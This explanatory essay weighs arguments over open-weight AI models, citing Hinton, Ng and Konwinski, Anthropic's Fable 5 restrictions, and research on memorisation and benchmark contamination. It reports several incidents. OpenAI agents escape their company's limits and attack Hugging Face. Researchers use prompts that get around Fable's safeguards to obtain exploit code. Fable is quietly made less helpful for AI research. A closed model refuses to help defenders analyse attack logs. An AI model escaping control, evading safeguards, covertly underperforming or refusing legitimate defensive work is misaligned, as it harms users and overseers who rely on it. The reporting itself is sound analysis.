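How much defenders gain also depends on the kind of attack. If a model can find a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can use the same model to find it first and send out a fix. A new biological virus is harder to defend against. Even if a model designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients, while the attacker needs to succeed only once. The comparison with nuclear material is therefore strongest for biological weapons, the example Hinton used in the Nobel interview.

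Many of his 2026 examples are about hacking, where the comparison is weaker. At the August event he described a computer worm that University of Toronto researchers had built cheaply with language models. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. He said an ordinary worm keeps looking for the same security flaw, while this one "looks around and finds a new security flaw".

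Open weights would make such a worm harder to stop. A company could close the account of a worm that relied on its closed model, whereas no single company could switch off a worm that ran an open-weight model on infected computers or rented servers. But defenders could use the same kind of model to search their own networks for the flaws before the worm arrived.

Researchers who study the risks are defenders too. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that "Safety is not secrecy" and that medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If AI could threaten the whole species, more of the best researchers should be able to work on it.

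Developers could answer part of this objection by lending weights to selected researchers under contract. However, if a company chose the researchers, it might leave out its harshest critics.

How to weigh a small chance of disaster against large everyday benefits remains an open question. Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% risk of AI destroying humanity within decades. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed that figure as "not grounded on science". In *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton answers that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

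The bus example shows why he thinks a risk can justify caution without proof that the disaster will happen. But the estimate covers AI in general, and much of that risk would remain if every developer kept its weights closed. Applying the example to open weights would require knowing how much a release adds to the risk and what people lose if the weights stay closed.

### Whether it is already too late

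Hinton seems to accept that cost is now less of a barrier to obtaining large open-weight models. According to Performance Golf's *AI Researchers Advocate for Openness Amid Safety Concerns* (2026), he said so in August 2026, when he also acknowledged how common open-weight models are but was still sceptical of them. That page is an AI-generated summary and does not quote him, so it is weak evidence of how much he meant to concede.

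Withholding a model does little to hinder attackers if one of the same size and ability is already public. Anyone who can rent the hardware can now use Kimi K3, for example, without paying to train it. A much smaller model with K3's abilities would add to the risk, because it would cost less to run and might fit on a machine that no hosting provider could shut off.

The argument still applies to stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5. Someone who wants Fable 5's abilities without Anthropic's safeguards must train a comparable model, steal one, wait for somebody to publish one or get around the safeguards. Each release removes the training cost only for models up to the released model's level of ability.

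Someone who can't get a model's weights may well gain the same abilities by waiting, since better chips and training methods make any given level of ability cheaper to reach. Keeping weights closed therefore delays access to dangerous abilities but can't prevent it forever. The delay is much more useful if people use it to fix software or prepare for epidemics.

Hinton also expects the most powerful models to come later. In May 2023 he thought that AI might become more intelligent than people in five to 20 years. In December 2024 he gave even odds of this within about four to 19 years. By August 2026 his range ran from the next few years to 20 years, according to WAV Group's *AI Legends* (2026), an account of the event with Li and Ng. If he is right, he gives up only a small part of his case by conceding that it is too late for today's open models.

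His policy is in some tension with his view of the industry. At the Toronto conference in 2024, he said that slowing AI down was not feasible because the economic incentives to speed up were too strong. Companies also have economic reasons to publish weights, so a ban on releases might fail as well.

A ban on releasing weights would restrict most companies less than a slowdown in AI development would. A company that keeps its weights closed can still build stronger models and sell access to them, as Anthropic does. Companies that use free weights to attract customers, including Moonshot and other Chinese developers, would lose the most, and they are also the hardest for Western governments to regulate.

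### The firms that keep weights closed

If developers stop releasing their strongest models, a few companies will control who can use them. Hinton accepted this in 2023, when he said after the Cambridge lecture that if AI was going to be dangerous, it "might work out better for a few big companies" to develop it along with ways to keep it under control. He preferred that these companies be in several countries, and wanted them to be required to put a lot of work into safety as they developed AI.

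He does not trust those companies to behave well on their own. When Stewart suggested that the heads of the big technology companies were competing to rule the world, Hinton said there was "sadly, quite a lot of truth" in it. He thought many people in the industry were driven by "the money and the power". *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his view that the companies focus on short-term profits.

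According to 凤凰网's *AI教父辛顿：今明年AI领域有可能发生切尔诺贝利等级的事故* (2026), a Chinese report of his interview with the Guardian, Hinton said in the autumn of 2026 that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk understand the dangers but don't take them seriously enough when commercial interests are at stake. However, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that he is pleased with Anthropic for warning about its own technology.

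Hinton's answer to concentrated control is government regulation. At the August event he complained that the industry had spent heavily to persuade people that AI development is an accelerator and regulation is the brakes. He thinks regulation is "like the steering wheel". He said "we cannot leave it to people like Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg" to decide the rules. At a minimum, he wants the law to require companies to test powerful systems before release and give the results to the government. In the Guardian interview he also asked for independent evaluations and common international standards.

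On 13 October 2026, Hinton and fellow neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter about models that can hack, along with about 400 other scientists. Constantin reports that the signatories want an international body to set standards for containing these models and to record containment failures.

The letter's main demands would apply even if nobody ever released weights. That July, OpenAI's own AI agents had escaped the company's limits and attacked Hugging Face. Hinton compared the incident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a warning that stopped short of catastrophe. Keeping weights closed protects against outsiders who would misuse a model, but it does not stop developers from losing control of their own models.

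In the industry letter of July 2026, supporters of open weights argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). A record of containment failures would help outsiders detect such failures, provided that companies had to report honestly.

A containment standard might also restrict releases, although Constantin does not say that the signatories asked for this. If the standard required developers to keep control of any model capable of serious hacking, they could not publish that model's weights.

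Hinton's doubts about the governments he would rely on weaken his case. He told Stewart that the world needs "strong democratic governments who cooperate", and that it is moving quickly towards authoritarian governments and less regulation. He has since said that Donald Trump understands "almost nothing" about AI. In 2025 he expected Europe and China to lead international efforts, because their leaders take the threat of an AI takeover seriously.

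That might help with takeover, where he thinks countries share an interest and will exchange research. He is less hopeful about misuse. For example, he does not expect countries to work together against election interference, because they are "all doing it to each other". His argument about weights is mainly about misuse, so Chinese concern about takeover would not by itself lead China to stop its companies from publishing models.

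When Stewart said that countries with nuclear weapons cooperate, Hinton said they do so "to stop other people having it." A similar arrangement for AI could keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it would leave everyone else dependent on the companies and governments that took part. Ng, who has argued with Hinton in public since 2023, objects to that dependence. Hinton's proposal for tests and outside evaluation would limit how carelessly the companies could act, but the companies would still decide who gets to use their models.

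## Ng's case against gatekeepers

Andrew Ng objects to any company or government deciding who may use AI and for what. He co-founded the research team Google Brain and was later chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. Gardels writes in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both once worked for Ng.

Ng makes most of his case in letters in his newsletter, The Batch. He argues that governments should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone, and that the benefits of cheap intelligence far exceed the harm from misuse. He also says large companies gain when people exaggerate the dangers. Since June 2026, when Anthropic's strongest public model became unavailable for almost three weeks, he has put more weight on a fourth point, that people need models nobody can take away.

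### Regulating applications instead of technology

Soon after a White House executive order on AI in 2023, Ng explained the distinction between applications and technology in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He compared AI to the electric motor, which is a technology, whereas a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. A regulator can work out what might go wrong with a blender, but not with motors in general, because people use them for so many things. Similarly, a model that engineers are testing in a data centre is technology, and it becomes an application when they build it into a product for, say, medical diagnosis.

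Suppose a company uses an open-weight model in an app that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer. Under Ng's approach, the regulator would test how often the app misses a cancer and hold the company responsible. The model's developer, who may not know the app exists, would have no duties. In his letter *Keep Open Source Free!* (November 2023), Ng criticised the draft EU AI Act for placing heavy reporting requirements on companies that build general models for others to use.

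The executive order treated the amount of computation used in training as a sign of risk. Ng compared this to regulating motors by horsepower. He admitted that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but said either could power machinery in a bioweapons lab. He would rather base the rules on what an application does and how many people it reaches. A chat service with 100 million users would have to disclose more than a research project with 100.

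Reach is a sensible measure for harms that grow with the number of users, such as misinformation, but a poor one for hacking or biological weapons, where one user may be enough. If a criminal runs an open-weight model at home, the application has only one user, so it ranks at the bottom of Ng's scale. Laws against hacking still apply, but the police have to find the criminal, probably after the attack.

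The comparison with motors also works better for some dangers than for others. A small model can give bad medical advice, but finding unknown flaws in widely used software takes a very capable one. Ng came close to accepting this in The Batch in early June 2026. He described Anthropic's Mythos, a model that excels at hacking, as a significant advance in finding vulnerabilities. He expected this to help defenders in the long run, since they can fix the flaws. Until then, attackers might exploit flaws that defenders hadn't had the resources to find, which he called "a legitimate risk".

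Ng supported a new executive order under which developers could voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government, a mild measure aimed at the technology itself. He still opposed making developers liable when others misuse their models. He compared overregulation to the rules in many US states that require hundreds of hours of training before someone may braid hair for money.

### Weighing benefits against misuse

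Ng argues that specialist doctors and good tutors are expensive because they take years to train, and that AI could make similar help cheap for everyone. In the November 2023 letter he compared AI to electricity, whose beneficial uses "far outstrip the nefarious ones". He said he would hate to see open source used in unjust wars, but he thought that slowing AI down to prevent this would sacrifice too much.

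For catastrophes, he proposes listing the steps that would have to happen, estimating the probability of each and multiplying. His example in the Senate statement is an AI that wipes out humanity within 100 years. He puts the chance that a leading system adopts such a goal at less than 1 in 1,000. He then gives less than 1 in 100 for other AI systems failing to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than 1 in 100 for its gaining the means to kill everyone:

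0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million

The low end of Hinton's estimate, 10%, is a million times higher than Ng's. Ng calls his own figure an illustration with debatable assumptions, and changing them can change the result greatly. Each step's probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, and an AI capable enough to attempt this might also be good at deceiving other systems and obtaining weapons. If the second and third steps each had a 1 in 2 chance, the total would be 1 in 4,000. The calculation also covers only an AI acting on its own, not a person using a released model to cause a disaster.

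On biological weapons, Ng argues that making and spreading a virus takes difficult laboratory work, even with advice from AI. He compares this to winning an Olympic medal, which is still very hard even though ChatGPT can give sensible advice on how to do it. He also suggests watching for rich drug companies using AI to create many cures quickly and cheaply, as a warning sign that should appear before AI lets a poorly funded terrorist make a dangerous organism.

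There has been some progress toward such cures. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for the company's protein experts, and that 9 of 14 protein targets had yielded strong candidates. These candidates are still a long way from being cures. Because drugs have to go through years of clinical trials and weapons do not, the cures could arrive too late to serve as a warning.

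### Who gains from fear

In October 2023, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they didn't want open-source rivals. He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers.

In a post on X reproduced in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), Hinton wrote that Ng was calling the extinction risk a "big-tech conspiracy" and countered, "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Hinton that he and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Elon Musk also joined the argument, saying the risk came from supercomputer clusters that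 cost billions, "not some startup in a garage". Ng and Hinton seem to have remained friendly. VentureBeat noted that Ng posted a photograph of himself at a party for Hinton's retirement from Google.

Hinton had left one of the companies that would supposedly profit from the fear, so his reply is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that the companies were. LeCun's version of the argument doesn't require anyone to be lying, because a sincere warning can still help a company that wants fewer competitors.

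Ng made a similar argument that week in his own letter in The Batch, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. He said he didn't doubt that many worried people were sincere, but that others had money to gain. Speakers earn fees, non-profits raise funds and legislators attract campaign contributions. He was especially worried that governments would require a licence for large models, which a company with a legal department can handle much more easily than a group of volunteers can.

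Someone who profits from a warning may still be right, so we can't judge how dangerous AI is from any of this. Ng also has interests here. His AI Fund backs startups, many of which would benefit from free models, and he sits on the board of Amazon.

The companies' public positions have also shifted. By late July 2026 OpenAI and Google had signed the industry letter in favour of open weights, and The Next Web described Anthropic as the last major AI lab that had not. Signing a letter commits a company to little, but the signatures make it harder to say that the big companies all want to suppress open models. Ng (2026) kept to his view, writing on X on 27 July that the idea that closed models are safer was "just regulatory capture", meaning that companies were trying to shape the rules to suit themselves.

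### The restrictions on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few vetted organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. When someone asked Fable for help with hacking or with most topics in biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch.

Anthropic did not notify users about another limit. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted it from the model's system card, a 319-page document on its testing and safeguards. If someone asked for help developing advanced language models, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic had deliberately made it less effective. The company gave two main reasons: recent models could speed up AI development, and Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing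 models. Enforcing the terms would avoid helping those "most willing to violate" them. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

Researchers protested, and on 10 June Anthropic said it would make the limit visible by openly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told Wired, in a statement Willison quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic kept the limit, and told Fortune that such terms were standard in the industry. It also cited national security.

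On 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

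The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had used prompts that got around Fable's safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

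Anthropic did not deny that governments should be able to stop a dangerous release, but it wanted them to use a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this order did not meet that standard. About 100 cybersecurity leaders also asked the government to reverse the order, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders.

On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI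 models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). In a letter to the company, he credited the talks with "significant progress" and noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on security assessments (quoted in The Batch, *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, 2026). Fable became available to the public again on 1 July.

### Two gatekeepers

Ng (2026), in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, saw these events as two gatekeepers exercising power. Anthropic had decided what people could use Fable for. The government then decided who could use it at all, and Anthropic had to obey.

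Ng thought Anthropic's restrictions on hacking and biological weapons seemed well justified, but he saw the one on AI research as a way to hinder competitors. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft barring customers from using its tools to write competing software. He also pointed out that Anthropic had itself benefited from open research, including the paper in which his former team at Google Brain introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. The restriction affected only 0.03% of traffic, but it was more important than that figure makes it look, because the few people affected were the ones who might have built an alternative to Claude.

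A customer who dislikes Anthropic's rules can switch to OpenAI, but switching offers much less protection against the US government, which could issue a similar order to OpenAI. Ng thought the export controls were a mistake and expected other countries to respond by securing their own supplies, as China had done when the United States restricted its access to computer chips. Gardels reports that Ng made the same point to a group of film-makers in Los Angeles. Ng said many countries were looking at open-weight models "because once they have all the numbers no one can ...".

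A company whose product ran on its own copy of an open-weight model would have noticed nothing on 12 June, but it would not have had a model as good as Fable. Even Kimi K3, released the following month, generally scored lower. A copy also doesn't come with a right to the next version. The Batch reported in June that Alibaba had kept the weights of its top Qwen models closed since late 2025, after years of publishing them. A country that relies on open weights can keep using the models it has, if it has enough chips, but depends on somebody else to release better ones.

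### From free software to weights

Ng's vocabulary has changed since 2023. In his November letter that year, he defended "open source software" and "open-source code", although he was also writing about companies that build general models. By Halloween 2024, in his letter *The Psychology of AI Doom* in The Batch, he was writing "open source/open weights models". His 2026 examples depend on weights. If Anthropic had published all of Fable's code but not its weights, the users it cut off in June would still have had no model to run.

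Supporters of open weights often borrow the older case for open-source software, though only part of it applies to weights. Nvidia's letter, for example, begins with the software pioneers of the 1980s. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026), written a week after the Fable order, describes open source as a way of sharing and building technology "publicly and transparently".

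The argument about independence carries over best, since a copy of either a program or a model keeps working after its supplier goes bankrupt or changes the terms. The freedom to adapt a program also carries over, because people can fine-tune a model. However, they can also fine-tune away its refusals, which have no equivalent in most open-source software.

The argument about security is harder to apply to open weights than to open-source code. Ng told the Senate that some of the most secure software is open source, because anyone can look for vulnerabilities and developers fix them quickly. He expected openness to help make AI safe too. The investor Martin Casado made a similar argument in his statement to the Senate, and wrongly said recent advances had "solved" the problem that nobody can explain how AI models reason. A programmer can find the faulty line in an open-source web browser,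 but nobody can point to the numbers in K3 that would make it help a fraudster. Outsiders can test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one, but if its developer corrects a flaw they find, criminals can keep using the uncorrected version.

People also learn to write their own programs from open-source software, but they learn much less about training a model from its weights. Ng's example of what openness has done for AI is the Transformer paper, which was published research, and a developer could release weights for years without publishing anything like it. An AI researcher whom Anthropic refuses to help can ask K3 for advice or fine-tune it, but can't learn from its weights how Moonshot trained it.

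### Nobody to refuse a dangerous user

Later in the article that reports Ng's remarks, Gardels raises the objection that if nobody can take a model away from a hospital, nobody can take it away from a terrorist either. He quotes Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as "much more concerned about the proliferation of open source". Schmidt wants developers to build in safeguards that malicious users can't undo. Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to develop more open-weight models, but concedes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove existing safeguards easily.

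Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, points out in *A big week for AI denialism* that if someone uses a closed model in a cyberattack, the company can suspend the account or tell the police. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither when someone runs it on their own machine.

Ng replied in July 2026 with *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. He agreed that models should refuse some requests, such as those for detailed directions on hurting people. But he compared a model to a hammer, which a manufacturer can make only so safe. In his view, whether a model helps or harms depends mostly on the person using it, so he would put more effort into making sure people use AI responsibly.

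Ng's main evidence was the attack that OpenAI's agents had just made on Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse its records of the attack with a closed model, which refused on safety grounds. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Hugging Face ran the model on its own computers, so it didn't have to send stolen passwords or other sensitive data to anyone else.

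The incident shows that a refusal can hurt a defender when the defender most needs help. It is weaker evidence that open models make the world safer overall. GLM 5.2 was useful because it would examine attack code without anyone first approving the user, which would be useful to an attacker too. A company with a closed model could instead exempt trusted defenders from its safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, but a victim who wasn't already exempt would have to apply during the attack.

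The comparison with a hammer works fairly well for ordinary crime, since punishing offenders can deter many people, but it works badly for Hinton's example of one person releasing a virus. That person may not care about punishment and could kill millions. Ng's answer to Hinton therefore depends on his belief that biological weapons are still very hard to make, even with AI. If he is right, losing the power to refuse dangerous users would do little harm.

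Ng's view of Fable's safeguards is hard to reconcile with his case against gatekeepers. He thought the limits on hacking and biological weapons were justified, but they last only while Anthropic keeps the weights private. He doesn't explain in his June or July letter whether a developer should publish the weights of a model that needs such limits.

### Konwinski's version of the argument

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, shares Ng's dislike of gatekeepers but is much more worried about the technology. He thinks advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. He understands why people want to restrict access and doesn't support "openness at all costs".

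He objects to who makes the decisions. He wrote that the problem with Anthropic secretly limiting Fable's help with AI research was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make", not that the company had decided badly. By that standard, a private company's restriction could be wise and still illegitimate. Ng is more willing to judge each restriction by its purpose, so he could accept Anthropic's limits on hacking.

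Konwinski's remedy would also cost far more than Ng's. Ng mainly asks governments not to burden developers, but Konwinski points out that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, so permission to build one is of little use to a university. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a shared research centre with its own large computers and access to the best models, so that scientists could work on advanced AI without joining a company. He admits that the centre could not match the budgets of the biggest labs.

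Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, likewise reject a choice between a few powerful labs and the spread of strong open models without safety oversight. If Hinton is right about misuse, their position and Konwinski's would still hold, but Ng's would be badly weakened. However, a research centre with dangerous models would also have to refuse some people access to them, so Konwinski would still have a gatekeeper, though one accountable to more people than just a company's owners.

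## The case that weights without code and data are not open enough

Some critics of open-weight releases want developers to publish more. They think a developer who releases only weights gets the credit people give to open-source software while withholding much of what made that software valuable.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, objected after The New York Times described a new open-weight model from Meta as "open-source". He wrote in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that open weight "piggybacks onto all the great press that open-source has" and offers few of the advantages. He compares a weights release to a cake without its recipe, because people can add icing but can't change the ingredients. He names Ai2's Olmo and Nvidia's Nemotron as models that do deserve to be called "open".

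James Landay, a computer scientist who helps lead Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), sympathises with the industry letter in favour of open weights but thinks it asks for too little. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he grants that people can run a downloaded model on their own machines and keep their data private, but says they can't see how the developer built it or why it behaves as it does. He calls this "open distribution" rather than an open model. His institute wants developers to release the code, the tools, and either the training data or a description of it thorough enough to audit.

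The Open Source Initiative, whose definition has much the same requirements, says open weights may be enough for some low-stakes uses but not for healthcare or self-driving vehicles. Others think the Initiative is too lenient. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) argued that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets developers keep any of it secret "makes no sense". Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, replied in the comments that developers must release all the data they can legally share. Schneier had already accepted medical records as a fair exception, but he would call a model trained on them "open weights".

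In practice, downloads have shifted away from the kind of openness the critics want. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and had annotators look up the details of 2,875 of the most popular models. Models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

### Removing a data source

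Marcus imagines a developer who suspects that AI would be safer if it had never learned from Reddit. With Kimi K3, the developer can't see whether Moonshot trained it on Reddit posts, let alone remove them from the training data. Fine-tuning could make K3 write less like a Reddit user, but whatever it learned from the posts would still be mixed into the same weights as everything else.

With a fully open model, the developer could delete the posts, run the training code again and compare the two models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed documents related to biological weapons from a training dataset, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest, and then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models given safeguards after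 training, and removing the documents did not worsen their performance on unrelated subjects. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

Retraining at this scale is within a university's reach. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Each of these models trained on 550 billion tokens:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

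If an H100 chip runs at 40% of its top speed, that takes about 16,000 chip-hours, or $32,000 at $2 an hour. Repeating the experiment on a model as large as K3 would cost far more, so in practice outsiders would test an idea on a small model and hope the result also held for the large one.

Marcus also gives the example of a company that wants to use a big developer's training process on its own data. This company needs the training code and a description of the method, but not the developer's data. So a developer worried about lawsuits over its data could still help this company, though not the one that wants to remove Reddit.

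### Checking for copyrighted or dangerous text

Anyone who has a training dataset can search it for a sentence from a novel or, with a reasonable amount of computation, for dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues first used a program to look for technical terms, then used a small language model to assess the documents that contained at least two of them. More than 90% of documents did not need the second step.

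Marcus says that outsiders who have only the weights are "out of luck" if they want to know how much a model repeats from its training data. That's too strong. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They took overlapping passages of 100 tokens from each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the chance that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This is the product of the chances of each token in turn:

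p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, p would be only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%. In the books they tested that were published after the models' training, the only passages that reached this threshold were text that also appears elsewhere, such as copyright notices and famous quotations.

This study needed the weights, which let the researchers calculate p by running the model once on each passage. Someone who could see only a chatbot's replies would have to make about 1,000 requests per passage to expect one success when p is 0.1%. *The Great Gatsby* alone has roughly 27,000 overlapping passages, so testing it this way would take about 27 million requests.

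Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. Passages that the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91% of the text, and the researchers got it to write out an almost perfect copy of the book from the opening words. Such passages covered only 0.38% of the novel *Sandman Slim*, yet both books were in Books3, a pirated collection that Meta used to train the model.

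Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta along with other authors, could not have shown from these results that Meta had used his book *Sandman Slim*. Testing the weights can reveal that a text was in the training data, but a negative result doesn't show that the text was absent. The tester also needs a copy of the text. A regulator who wants to know which texts on biological weapons a model was trained on may not know which documents to test for.

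### Finding test answers in the training data

Developers advertise their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the questions were in the training data, a model may score well by reproducing memorized answers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each of 500 well-known mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, and usually went on to give the right answer. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed the problem word for word 3.8% of the time. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero.

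Qwen's memorization of test problems had already misled other researchers. Several groups had reported that Qwen improved at mathematics even when they rewarded it at random during training, which seemed to show something surprising about how models learn. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards helped. They concluded that the random rewards had mostly helped Qwen recall answers. If Alibaba had published the training data, the other groups could have checked it for the test problems before they began.

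Memorisation is seldom this obvious. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three statistical methods for detecting test questions in the training data of 25 models. Only 201 of 335 checks (60%) gave the right result. One method compares how well a model predicts the test questions with how well it predicts similar questions that it has certainly never seen. This worked when the two sets were closely matched, but it could raise false alarms when they differed only in style. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that even a good detector can only find contamination and cannot rule it out.

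Researchers also need fully open models to test whether their detectors work. *Test of Time* (2025) and *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) both used Olmo models for this because their developer had disclosed what was in the training data.

Searching the data directly is much more effective. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text, including everything from the final stages. In the data for one late stage, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic test on which Ai2 had reported Olmo's score. The main step took two days on eight H100s, which would cost less than $800 at $2 per GPU-hour.

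Ettinger and colleagues had built a tool to remove test questions but concentrated on data from an earlier stage. Ai2 has since fixed the mistake.

Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for training examples that posed the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every question in the programming test MBPP and for 76% of the questions in another, CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these examples. Other developers use similar filters, so their data probably has the same problem. Spiesberger and colleagues worry that readers will think Olmo is unusually bad, and that this will discourage other developers from publishing their data.

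Publishing data doesn't entirely remove the need to trust the developer. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, notes that it is very hard to verify that a developer trained a model on the data it published. The surest check would be to repeat the training, which few people can afford. But a developer that publishes a false dataset takes a bigger risk than one that publishes nothing, since employees could expose it, or the model could reproduce memorised passages that aren't in the dataset.

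### Whether people prefer to modify the weights

Some people argue that open-weight models can be called "open source" because source code is the form programmers prefer to modify, and people who modify a model usually start from its weights. Suppose a hospital wants a model that writes discharge letters in the hospital's format. If Ai2 offered it either Olmo's weights or the trillions of tokens they were trained on, the hospital would take the weights and fine-tune them on some of its old letters. The training data would be useless to it without millions of dollars' worth of computing.

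Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of developers on Hugging Face who compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. Many users now get models through them rather than directly from the original developers. The Open Source Initiative's claim that open weights mostly limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning" understates the value of this work, since a compressed model may be the only version that runs on someone's computer.

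Weights are a good starting point for adding to what a model learned or redirecting it. A company can teach a model its product names, a new writing style or a new task. Removing something is harder. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that found fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can bring a hidden ability back. A company can train a model not to mention a competitor's secret, but the most reliable way to make sure nobody can extract it is to train a model on data that doesn't include it.

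Weights are also a poor starting point for a developer who wants to make more basic changes, such as a different mix of data, a different number of weights or a vocabulary that suits another alphabet. Some of these changes are possible with the old weights, but others require training a new model from scratch. Marcus compares fine-tuning to adopting an adult stray dog and trying to retrain it, which can work but isn't the same as training the dog from the start.

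Developers can make this easier by releasing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. With a checkpoint from just before mid-training, someone can redo mid-training with different data without repeating pre-training. This wouldn't remove the influence of Reddit posts if they were in the pre-training data, but it would help with anything added later. The K2 Team's 380 checkpoints are therefore useful for retraining with different data as well as for research into how models learn.

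Retraining is expensive, but that doesn't make weights source code, just as a compiled file would still be a binary if compiling it took $100,000 of computing. The expense does explain why so few users mind not having the data. The preferred form depends on the job. A hospital adapting a model wants the weights, while a developer planning the model's successor also wants the data and code.

### Whether more people examining a model makes it safer

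Ng expects scrutiny to make AI safer, as it does open-source software. That depends on how people find a flaw, work out where it is and repair it.

Suppose a server lets other computers test their connection by sending a word and its length, and the server replies with the same word. Someone sends "bird" but says it has 500 letters. A badly written program sends back "bird" followed by the next 496 characters in its memory, which may include passwords. A tester can find this flaw by sending odd requests. A programmer can then locate the code that handles such requests, see that it never checks the length, and add a line that does. Other programmers can read the new line and confirm that it works.

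OpenSSL, an open-source program that much of the internet relied on, had a flaw like this for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. So publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. But once somebody noticed the flaw, programmers could find its cause and fix it.

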